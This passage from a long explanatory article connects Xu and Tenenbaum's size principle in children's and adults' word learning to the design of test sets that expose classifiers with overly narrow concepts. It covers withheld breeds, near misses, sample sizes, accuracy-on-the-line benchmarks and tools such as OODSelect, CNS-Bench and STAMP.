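provided h covers all of them, and 0 otherwise. A smaller meaning spreads its probability over fewer things, so it gives each example a higher probability. This advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a meaning after the examples is proportional to the probability of the examples given that meaning, multiplied by the meaning's prior probability, which is how likely the learner thought it was beforehand. Suppose "dog" covers ten times as many animals as "Dalmatian", and the learner starts out thinking "dog" is 20 times as likely because people name breeds much less often. Each Dalmatian the learner sees divides that ratio by 10. "Dog" is still ahead by 2 to 1 after one example, but "Dalmatian" is ahead by 5 to 1 after two and by 50 to 1 after three.

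If the learner considers only these two meanings, the probability that a Labrador is a fep falls from 67% after one Dalmatian to 2% after three. The percentage for the adults' choices fell less steeply, from 76% to 16%, but this example uses invented sizes and an invented prior, so the difference is not evidence against the theory.

The rule also explains how people respond to three different dogs. "Dalmatian" has probability zero because it does not cover a terrier. "Animal" covers all three examples, but it is a much larger category than "dog", so each example makes it less likely relative to "dog".

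Xu and Tenenbaum estimated the sizes and priors in their own model from adults' ratings of how similar the objects were. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the adults' choices. The correlation rose to 0.99 when they gave "dog", "pepper" and "truck" ten times the prior probability, a figure they chose to fit the data. The model did not need this adjustment to fit children's choices.

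The close fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the researchers collected the ratings from the same adults after the word task and told them to use the aspects of the objects that had mattered in their choices. The stronger evidence is that the model no longer reproduced the narrowing when the researchers removed the size principle.

The prior is just as necessary. If every possible set of objects were equally likely in advance, the size principle would always favour the set that contained only the examples, and the learner would never apply the word to anything new.

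### How the examples were chosen

The 50-to-1 result assumes that the speaker could have picked any dog. Suppose instead that the speaker picks at random from the dogs nearby, and a share a of them are Dalmatians. If "fep" means "dog", each example is a Dalmatian with probability a. If it means "Dalmatian", every example is one. After n Dalmatians, the odds in favour of "dog" are therefore

20 × aⁿ to 1

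This gives the following probabilities that "fep" means "dog":

| Dalmatians seen | A tenth of nearby dogs are Dalmatians | Half are | All are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 91% | 95% |
| 2 | 17% | 83% | 95% |
| 3 | 2% | 71% | 95% |
| 6 | Below 0.1% | 24% | 95% |

In the last column, the speaker had only Dalmatians to show, so it is no coincidence that all the examples are Dalmatians. Seeing more of them is no evidence that the word means "Dalmatian", and the learner should keep the original preference for "dog".

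People seem to take account of how examples were chosen. In another 2007 experiment, Xu and Tenenbaum used unfamiliar computer-drawn objects that fell into groups and subgroups. The experimenter either used a new word to name three objects from the same subgroup, or named one and promised the child a sticker for correctly pointing out two more. The children chose very similar objects to be safe, so the three examples were essentially the same in both conditions. But the children's own choices gave no evidence of how widely the word applied, because they didn't yet know what it meant. Both children and adults applied the word only to the subgroup when the experimenter had chosen all the examples, and extended it to the wider group when they had chosen two themselves.

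### The dispute over timing and order

In *Learning Words*, Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) proposed a different explanation for the narrowing. Three Dalmatians shown side by side are easy to compare, so people may notice and remember their shared details. Outside the laboratory, people more often meet the examples of a word at different times.

Researchers first repeated the original task with 19 adults, who included 48% of the other dogs, peppers and trucks after one example and 11% after three of the same kind. They then showed 20 other adults the three examples one at a time, for a second each. The effect reversed, and these adults included 31% after one example and 53% after three. A third experiment used six examples, which should have strengthened the effect under the size principle. People included 40% after one example and 52% after six, but the difference was not significant.

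Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, noticed that the two teams had also ordered their trials differently. The original adult experiment began with the one-example trials, while Spencer and colleagues' experiments with examples shown one at a time began with the trials that had several examples of the same kind.

Lewis and Frank ran 12 experiments with 50 online participants each, and registered their plans for ten of them in advance. They varied the timing, the order, the grouping of trials, and whether the same word appeared in both kinds of trial. They measured the effect by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. Here a positive value means that people included more of the other dogs after one example than after three. The results fell into these ranges:

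| | One-example trials first | Three-example trials first |
|---|---|---|
| Examples all visible together | 1.10 to 1.27 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| Examples shown one at a time | 1.24 to 1.43 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

They reproduced both teams' findings, but only the order of the trials reliably predicted the size of the effect. When the one-example trials came first, the narrowing was just as strong with examples shown one at a time as with examples shown together.

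Spencer and colleagues concluded from two checks that order didn't matter. But the gap between one example and three was only 8 and 4 percentage points in those checks, compared with 38 in their first experiment.

Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had already seen three Dalmatians treated the single Dalmatian as a fourth, and so interpreted the word narrowly in both kinds of trial. This doesn't easily explain why the same thing happened when the single Dalmatian had a new name, though they think participants may have paid little attention to the names. Their explanation for the reversal when examples were shown one at a time is only speculative. Trial order can't explain the children's results, because no child had both one-example and three-example trials.

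Timing may still matter. In *Word learning as category formation*, Caplan (2025) reanalysed Lewis and Frank's data and found that the number of examples and their timing each affected how widely people applied a word. The two analyses are compatible because timing could change the answers after one example and after three by similar amounts, leaving the difference between them unchanged.

Caplan also offers a model that produces the narrowing without comparing every possible meaning. The learner builds one candidate meaning from the features of the objects seen so far, and revises it only when a new example fits badly. The model's choices matched people's in seven experimental conditions. So the narrowing is well supported, at least in adults, but it doesn't show that people calculate anything like (1/|h|)ⁿ. Xu and Tenenbaum did not claim that they do; their theory describes which inferences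 would be rational, not the mental steps behind them.

### Variety can slow early learning

The new words in these experiments named familiar kinds of object. When people have to learn a skill or a category itself, variety often makes learning harder at first. Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022), in *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, reviewed research from many fields and concluded that more variable input tends to have this effect but eventually leads to more general and robust performance. The review covered more than 150 studies, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *The role of variability* (2022).

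A tennis player who always practises serving to the same spot has only one movement to learn, and may soon look better than a player who practises serving to several. Testing both players on that spot at this stage would favour the narrower training. Similarly, in Madan and colleagues' networks, variety lowered accuracy on familiar combinations and raised it on new ones.

The review distinguishes at least four kinds of variability, which Cosmos' *The variation advantage* illustrates with tennis:

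- the number of different examples, such as the number of places to aim a serve
- how much the examples differ from one another
- the surroundings, such as the court and the opponent
- the schedule, meaning the order and spacing of practice

Studies of people, like studies of classifiers, can fail to separate the number of training examples from how much those examples differ. Gorman describes a common design in which the high-variability group trains on a larger number of unique examples, so both factors change together. The dissertation *How categories master variability* separates the two, and reports that people generalised more widely when a category's examples differed more, but not when they saw many different examples of an already diverse category.

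Varied practice can also help simply because it includes an example close to the test. Gorman and Goldstone (2022) point out in *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice* that much of the research has not accounted for this. If one group practises throwing a ball 5 metres and another practises 3 and 7 metres, a test at 8 metres favours the second group even if neither has learned a general rule about throwing.

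### How far the comparison with classifiers goes

A classifier whose only examples of dogs are poodles may learn as narrow a concept as a person who has seen three Dalmatians, but perhaps for different reasons. Standard classifier training does not explicitly apply the size principle. Both "is a poodle" and "is a dog" fit a training set of poodles and cats perfectly, and adding more poodles does not make the loss penalise "is a dog" for covering breeds that never appear.

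Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if a standard neural network is trained only on Dalmatians called "feps", the word occurs equally often with the features of Dalmatians and the features of dogs in general, however many examples there are. If the network still learns that "fep" means only Dalmatians, that comes from its inductive bias, such as a preference for simple shortcuts.

Generative classifiers, which estimate how probable a photograph is given its label, come closer to the size principle. The more probability such a model assigns to Dalmatians, the less it has left for poodles, so training on poodles alone favours a narrow distribution. The model may still classify a Dalmatian correctly if the photograph is even less probable given the label "cat".

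People also start with much more knowledge. The adults in these experiments already knew about Dalmatians, dogs and animals, and only had to work out which category the new word named. A network trained from scratch has to learn the category as well. Three different dogs were enough for the adults, but a classifier may need more than three breeds. The crowd workers who sorted photographs of unseen breeds in the BREEDS study also had the advantage of prior knowledge.

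Ram, Grinfeld and Liberman (2024), in *Anticipated variability increases generalization of predictive learning*, also found that people generalised more broadly when they expected later examples to differ more from those they had learned from. Standard training, by contrast, uses only the photographs and their labels. These don't specify whether the classifier will be used at a poodle show or in a public park, or whether the photographs are a random sample of dogs or all come from one breeder.

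The developer does have this information and also knows what "dog" means, so a suspicious coincidence is evidence about the sample rather than the word. If one dog in 20 were a poodle, the chance that ten randomly chosen dogs were all poodles would be about one in ten trillion. A developer who opens a folder labelled "dog" and finds ten poodles should conclude that the folder is not a random sample of dogs.

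## Choosing test data that reveals a narrow concept

A test set can reveal that a classifier's concept of "dog" is too narrow only if it includes dogs that the concept leaves out. A test set drawn at random from the same collection as the training data may contain few of these dogs or none. Developers find the fault more reliably when the test set includes whole breeds withheld from training, familiar animals in unfamiliar settings, and animals that merely resemble dogs. To measure how well the classifier generalises to new breeds, the number of breeds in the test set often matters more than the number of photographs.

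### What a random split misses

Suppose 95% of the dogs in a collection are poodles and 5% belong to various other breeds. The developer sets aside 2,000 of the dogs at random, trains on the rest, and finds that the classifier recognises 98% of the poodles and 55% of the others. The share of all the test dogs that it recognises is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 55% = 95.85%

or about 96%. The 1,900 poodles produce 38 errors and the 100 other dogs produce 45, so a twentieth of the dogs cause more than half of the errors. In a park where only 5% of the dogs are poodles, the same classifier would recognise about 57% of the dogs.

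A random split gives the test set roughly the same mix of breeds as the training set, so a test set ten times as large would measure the 96% more precisely but would not bring it closer to 57%.

The average can also lead the developer to choose the wrong classifier. A classifier that recognised 96% of the poodles and 85% of the other dogs would score 95.45%, slightly less than the first, although it would miss only a third as many of the other dogs.

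### Deciding what counts as a dog

The developer first has to decide what the label should cover, ideally before seeing any results. Puppies surely count, but whether dingoes, wolf-dog crosses and cartoon dogs count depends on what the classifier is for, which can't be determined from the photographs. Photographs on which careful people still disagree belong in a separate set, since disagreements about the word would otherwise look like mistakes by the classifier.

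The next step is to list how the animals will vary when the classifier is used (breed, age, pose, background, camera and so on) and to count the training photographs of dogs and of cats that show each variant. The counts can reveal variants that are missing from the training set and variants that appear mostly with one class. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) illustrates both problems with photographs of people. When everyone in the training set had black hair, the classifier was less confident about people with grey hair. When hair colour was correlated with gender in training and the test reversed the correlation, the classifier's predictions also reversed.

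If every dog and cat in the training set was photographed in a studio, the test set needs photographs taken elsewhere. If the training photographs show dogs on grass and cats on sofas, the test set needs dogs on sofas and cats on grass. Randomly splitting the original data into training and test sets would not provide either kind of photograph.

### Withholding whole breeds

To test whether a classifier recognises new breeds, the developer keeps every photograph of some breeds out of training. Holding back a tenth of the photographs of each breed would not test this, because every test dog would belong to a breed seen in training. The choice of breeds also affects the result, as the easier and harder BREEDS splits showed. A random choice suits a claim about breeds in general, while a developer worried about the worst case should withhold the breeds least like the rest.

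The breeds should go into three groups: one for training, one for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, and one for the final test. A developer with only ten breeds may have too few to split this way. The developer could instead train ten classifiers, leaving a different breed out of each one's training data, and test each classifier on the breed left out. This gives a result for all ten breeds, provided the developer fixes the settings without looking at those results. Each result describes a classifier trained on nine breeds, so it may slightly understate how well a final classifier trained on all ten would do.

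Related images have to be kept together in either the training set or the test set. If photographs of one dog are in both, the classifier can get the test photograph right by recognising that dog or its living room. The same applies to frames from one video, to near-copies, and often to all images from one source, which is why field studies hold out all the images from certain cameras or hospitals.

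Training and test sets can easily overlap by accident. In *MetaShift*, Liang and Zou (2022) sort photographs into sets such as "dog with grass" and "dog with frisbee", and a photograph of a dog chasing a frisbee on grass belongs to both. They therefore remove from training any image that is also in the test set.

### Crossing the animal with its surroundings

If every Dalmatian in the test data is on a beach and no dog in the training data was, a low score could be due to the breed or the beach. The developer can separate the two by testing familiar and new breeds in both familiar and new places, along with cats in those same places.

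Photographs with labelled surroundings make this easier. Liang and Zou took Visual Genome, in which annotators had listed the objects in each image, and used those lists to form 12,868 sets of images across 410 classes, with each set defined by its context. They also calculated a distance between sets, which is smaller when their contexts tend to occur in the same photographs.

In one experiment they trained cat-versus-dog classifiers on 400 images and tested them on 129 photographs of dogs with shelves. The training cats were always on sofas and beds, and only the training dogs changed:

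| Surroundings of the training dogs | Distance from the test set | Accuracy on dogs with shelves |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinets and beds | 0.44 | 84.4% |
| Bags and boxes | 0.71 | 60.5% |
| Benches and bikes | 1.12 | 35.7% |
| Boats and surfboards | 1.43 | 24.0% |

Random guessing would get about 50% of these dogs right, so 24% means that the classifier was relying on a misleading clue. It had probably learned to treat indoor scenes as a sign of a cat. The fall in accuracy therefore reflects more than distance. Because the training cats were indoors, placing more of the training dogs outdoors made the background more useful for telling them apart in training, but more misleading in the test. The test contained only dogs, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would have scored 100%.

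Liang and Zou's second experiment avoids that weakness by crossing the two animals with two settings. Most of the 1,700 training images showed indoor cats or outdoor dogs, while the test had 144 images of each of the four combinations. When outdoor cats and indoor dogs made up 12% of the training images, a classifier with standard training averaged 84.0% accuracy, and 71.5% on its worst combination. At 6%, accuracy on the worst combination was 70.1%, a difference of only two photographs. At 1%, average accuracy was 75.9%, and accuracy on the worst combination was 56.2%.

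### Wolves, sheep and other near misses

A test that contains only dogs can't reveal a concept that is too broad. The remedy is to add near misses, which resemble dogs but fall outside the intended class. Here is how four rules would do on different animals, if the classifier can answer either "dog" or "not a dog":

| Rule | Poodle | Bichon frise | Dalmatian | Curly-coated sheep | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
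| Is a dog | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Is a poodle | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Has a curly coat | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Is anything other than a cat | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

These rules all give the same results on a test of poodles and cats, but each produces a different pattern of errors on the other animals. Although a real network seldom follows one rule this neatly, its pattern of errors still suggests which kind of training photograph to add.

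A strict dog-versus-cat classifier has no correct answer for a wolf. The developer can add a third label, allow the classifier to output no label, or assume that it will never be used on wolves. Near misses such as wolves also need a separate score. If a test contains 1,000 animals that are not dogs, and 50 of them are wolves, a classifier that labels every wolf a dog can still be right about 95% of the animals.

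Near misses matter most when a developer tries to fix a narrow concept, because lowering the threshold for "dog" makes the classifier recognise the breeds it had missed but also label wolves as dogs. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, so reporting only worst-group accuracy can make an over-broad classifier look like an improvement.

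### How many photographs

A score from a small test is imprecise even when the photographs are well chosen. If the true accuracy is p and the test has n independent photographs, about 95% of such tests will give a score within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of p. At 80% accuracy this is about ±8 points for 100 photographs and ±4 for 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many photographs, so ±2 points would require about 1,540.

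These numbers apply to each subgroup the developer wants to report on. In the opening example, a random test of 1,000 dogs would contain about 50 that are not poodles, and the 55% accuracy on those dogs would have a margin of error of ±14 points. Reducing the margin to ±4 points takes about 600 dogs of other breeds. A developer who drew the test dogs at random would need nearly 12,000 to get that many, so collecting the rare breeds deliberately takes much less work. To estimate overall accuracy in a particular place, the developer can then weight each breed's score by how common the breed is there.

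A test set with several photographs of each animal gives a less precise result than one with the same number of photographs, each of a different animal. Suppose 400 photographs show 40 dogs, ten of each, and the results for two photographs of the same dog have a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction divides 400 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, so the set is equivalent to 73 independent photographs, and the margin of error is ±9 points instead of ±4.

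A perfect score needs a margin of error too. If a classifier gets all 30 Dalmatians right, its true error rate could still be nearly 10%, because a classifier with that error rate would get all 30 right about one time in twenty.

When a test reports scores for many subgroups, some will look weak by chance. If a classifier recognises 20 breeds equally well, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and is tested on 100 photographs per breed, the lowest of the 20 scores will average about 72%. A developer should therefore report the number of photographs and the margin of error beside each breed's score, and test the lowest-scoring breeds again on new photographs before concluding that the classifier is worse at recognising them.

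### How many breeds

More photographs of the same ten breeds give a better picture of those ten, but a claim about unseen breeds in general rests on a sample of breeds. Suppose a classifier's accuracy averages 80% over all breeds, with a standard deviation of 15 points from breed to breed. If the developer tests k breeds chosen at random, with m photographs of each, the standard error of the average is

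√(0.15²/k + 0.1375/(k × m))

The 0.15² is the variance between breeds, and the 0.1375 (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.15²) is the average chance variation in a single photograph within a breed. Raising m shrinks only the second term.

| Breeds | Photographs of each | Total photographs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4.8 points |
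| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.9 points |

With ten breeds, the standard error stays near 5 points however many photographs the developer takes. The 95% margin is about ±11 points, because ten breeds give only a rough estimate of the spread between breeds. A hundred photographs spread across a hundred breeds give a more precise average than 10,000 photographs of ten breeds.

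One photograph per breed can't show which breeds the classifier gets wrong, so the right design depends on the question. A kennel that keeps only ten breeds needs many photographs of each. The same applies to cameras and hospitals. Testing on 50,000 scans from each of two new hospitals gives only two examples of how the classifier performs at a new hospital.

### Accuracy on the line

Most developers test for new conditions with public benchmarks rather than building their own. Some of these benchmarks were made by repeating an earlier data collection. ImageNet-V2, for example, is a newer test set for ImageNet that closely followed the original procedure. Small differences in how such sets are collected are enough to lower accuracy substantially, but classifiers that do better on the old set nearly always do better on the new one.

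In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues found this pattern well beyond re-collected test sets. They trained more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours, and plotted source against target accuracy, as is done to calculate effective robustness. The points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. Source accuracy accounted for 99.6% of the variation in target accuracy among 219 models tested on ImageNet-V2, and 98.4% among 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data from the same distribution moved the model along the line rather than off it.

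A tight line means that accuracy on the old data predicts which models will do better on the new data, though accuracy may still be lower on the new data. This relationship is far more regular than the error bounds from learning theory would suggest.

A model's accuracy on data from its training sources does not always predict its accuracy on data from new ones. In Camelyon17, a set of breast-tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread. For wildlife cameras, performance on the training cameras accounted for 88% of the variation in performance on new cameras among models pretrained on ImageNet, but only 54% among those trained from scratch.

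Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks can't show the benefit of avoiding shortcuts, because they don't change the shortcuts in a way that hurts models that rely on them. A model that gained source accuracy by using a shortcut should lose accuracy when the shortcut stops working. If they are right, the absence of such a loss on these benchmarks doesn't show that shortcuts are rarely a problem in practice.

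The coat and muzzle rules from the theory section show how this can happen. Each column below gives their accuracy on equal numbers of dogs and cats:

| Rule | Poodles (source) | Bichons frises | Dalmatians | Nine bichons to one Dalmatian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle shape | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Coat curl | 100% | 100% | 50% | 95% |

Coat curl, the rule with the higher source accuracy, also does better on bichons, which is consistent with accuracy on the line, but it does worse than the other rule on Dalmatians. The mixture in the last column has too few Dalmatians to reverse the order, so a benchmark with that mixture would make coat curl look like the better rule.

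A test exposes a shortcut only if the misleading correlation is reversed or much weaker in the test data, according to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. In a standard set of coloured digits, for example, the correlation between colour and label is reversed in one of the three domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that the methods it compared were accurate in the other two domains and did badly only in the reversed one.

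Benchmarks that show accuracy on the line are still useful. If the only dogs a classifier will encounter have curly coats, the bichon test is the relevant one and coat curl is a good rule. But success on that test is not evidence that the classifier has learned "dog".

### Searching for the images that reverse the trend

In real benchmarks, nobody knows in advance which images will reveal a narrow concept, as the Dalmatians do. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches for such images automatically. It starts with a table of which models classified which test images correctly, then picks a fixed number of images on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their source accuracy.

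Classifiers' accuracy on photographs from one wildlife camera had a correlation of 0.89 with their accuracy at the training cameras. OODSelect found up to 1,000 of the photographs, about 16% of the set, for which the correlation was −0.77. These included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, whereas the photographs it left out resembled the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the overall correlation was 0.86, but it was −0.60 for 55,000 of the 71,433 images. In a set of 3,929 drawings, the largest subset with a clear negative correlation contained only 250 images.

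Choosing images to produce a negative correlation exaggerates it somewhat. To guard against this, the researchers measured the final correlations on models that were not used in the selection. They also checked that random subsets kept the positive correlation and that the images misclassified most often showed almost no correlation, so the method doesn't simply collect difficult pictures. But they used the same images for the selection and the final measurement, so the negative correlation might be weaker on new photographs from that camera.

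People also have to work out what the selected images have in common. In the X-rays, one group of lung-lining conditions made up 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set, which is a weak clue. Older methods such as Slice Finder search over recorded attributes, so their results are easier to interpret, but they can't find a subgroup that nobody has recorded. All of these methods need labelled data from the new setting, and OODSelect also needs hundreds or thousands of trained models.

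### Edited and generated tests

Besides searching for existing images, a developer can change an example and see whether the classifier's answer changes as it should. In language research, a contrast set contains examples with small edits that change the correct label. For example, "a thriller that never lets up" might become "a thriller that never gets going". A classifier that relied on the word "thriller" would give both the same rating. The equivalent for dogs would be two photographs of the same lawn, one with a dog and one with a fox.

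Paired tests can reveal weaknesses that average scores don't predict. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) gave AI programs tasks on websites, then replaced only a chart with a misleading version. A program's success rate with the normal charts had almost no correlation (−0.07) with the share of those successes it kept after the change, and even the programs that kept the most lost about 40%. Like a contrast set, this test compares results before and after a small change, but here the correct answer stays the same.

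Image generators can produce changes that would be hard to photograph. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model modified so that one number controls how much of a change, such as snow, appears in a picture while the object keeps roughly the same shape. It includes 14 changes of weather and style at five strengths. This makes it possible to find each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier mislabels it. The ranking of more than 40 classifiers depended on the kind of change and its strength, so a test with a single level of snow could favour a classifier that does worse than others in heavier snow.

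Some errors on generated images come from the generator rather than from an added change such as snow. A standard network recognised 68% of generated images with no added weather or style, and 74% after the researchers adapted the generator to ImageNet. A strong change can also erase the object. The researchers' automatic filter removed 88% of the images that no longer showed the right class, but also 12% of the good ones. A filter based on CLIP alone removed 90% of the bad images and 36% of the good ones. Many of those good images were hard, so removing them made the classifier look more robust than it was.

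The main types of test compare as follows. ObjectNet, the example of controlled collection, tests 113 of ImageNet's classes with changed viewpoints and backgrounds.

| Type of test | Example | What it can detect | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated collection | ImageNet-V2 | Sensitivity to small differences in collection | Shares most of the original's gaps |
| Controlled collection | ObjectNet | Reliance on usual viewpoints and backgrounds | Covers only the factors its makers chose |
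| Contrast set | Edited film reviews | Reliance on words that usually go with a label | Takes careful work by hand |
| Labelled surroundings | MetaShift | Reliance on particular contexts | Contexts often change together |
| Graded generated changes | CNS-Bench | The strength of change at which a classifier fails | Some images no longer show the class |
| Automatic search | OODSelect | Failures that nobody has named | Needs labelled target data and many models |

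ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and CNS-Bench do not replace a test on withheld breeds. The first two use classes that ImageNet networks have already learned, and CNS-Bench changes the weather around a dog rather than its breed.

### Breeds that the model has already seen

As with BREEDS, a model's pretraining data may have included the withheld breed. This doesn't matter if a developer only wants to know whether the finished classifier recognises Dalmatians, which can be tested directly. But to find out whether training on poodles teaches a network about other breeds, the developer has to rule out that the network learned about them during pretraining.

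If the pretraining data are public, searching the captions for breed names will find some of the overlap. Using photographs taken after the data were collected rules out exact copies but not other pictures of the same breed. Testing the model before training it on any poodles also helps. If it already recognises 90% of Dalmatians at that point, it didn't learn to do so from the poodle photographs.

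The same uncertainty affects comparisons between pretraining sets. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently as they moved from the usual ImageNet data to two larger collections. The networks may have learned better general features from the larger collections, or those collections may just have contained more examples of the rare groups.

### Tuning on the test

A developer who keeps adjusting a classifier to improve its score on the test breeds is using those breeds for training. Suppose 20 versions of a classifier all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors on 100 test photographs are independent. The best of the 20 would score about 87% on average. Real versions share many of their errors, so the best score usually exaggerates accuracy by less than this, but the exaggeration grows as the developer tries more versions. This is the reason to choose settings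 on a separate group of breeds.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for handling new domains is incomplete unless it states how to choose between versions of the model. They compared nine methods on seven datasets under the same conditions and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best results on every dataset.

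The score used to decide when to stop training also matters. Yang and colleagues compared several stopping rules on six datasets. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy an average of 15.0 points below the best available. Stopping when accuracy on the worst-performing class was highest reduced the gap to 1.8 points, and this rule requires no subgroup labels. On the cat-and-dog photographs from MetaShift, however, the two rules were almost equally good. Neither rule would help if all the dogs in the collection were poodles, because accuracy on "dog" would then be accuracy on poodles.

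### Predicting accuracy without target data

Sometimes a developer has no photographs from the place where the classifier will be used. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, a preprint from September 2026, propose a score that ranks classifiers by how well they should cope with new data, using source images alone. For chest X-rays, they compare a classifier's outputs for two X-rays of the same patient and for X-rays of two different patients. If SV is the average squared difference for same-patient pairs and AV is the average for different-patient pairs,

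STAMP = 1 − SV/AV

The score is close to 1 when the outputs hardly change between X-rays of the same patient but differ between patients. For photographs, the score uses pairs from the same class and pairs from different classes.

Among 44 X-ray models, the STAMP ranking correlated at 0.84 to 0.86 with the ranking by performance on three outside collections. On a fourth, which tested only for pneumonia, the correlation was 0.31. It rose to 0.66 when Mahbub and Biswas calculated STAMP from the pneumonia output alone.

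Performance on labelled source images had a slightly higher average correlation over the four collections (0.727) than STAMP (0.715), so a developer with source labels would gain little from STAMP in this case. For 27 ImageNet models, however, the STAMP score had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on ObjectNet, and still 0.95 after allowing for ImageNet accuracy, so it seems to have added information there.

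The theory behind STAMP assumes that the shift is limited and that labels keep their meaning. It doesn't cover cases where the source images lack the property that will change. When the source contains only poodles and cats, the coat rule gives every poodle one answer and every cat the other, so its STAMP is 1. The muzzle rule is wrong for a tenth of each class, so its answers vary within a class and its STAMP is 0.78. STAMP therefore favours the coat rule, which would miss every Dalmatian.

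Other scores that use only the poodle and cat photographs have a similar limit, because those photographs fit both a customer who wants a dog detector and one who wants a poodle detector. If the customer wants a dog detector, a dozen photographs of Dalmatians would show that the muzzle rule is better, since it would get about eleven right and the coat rule would get none.
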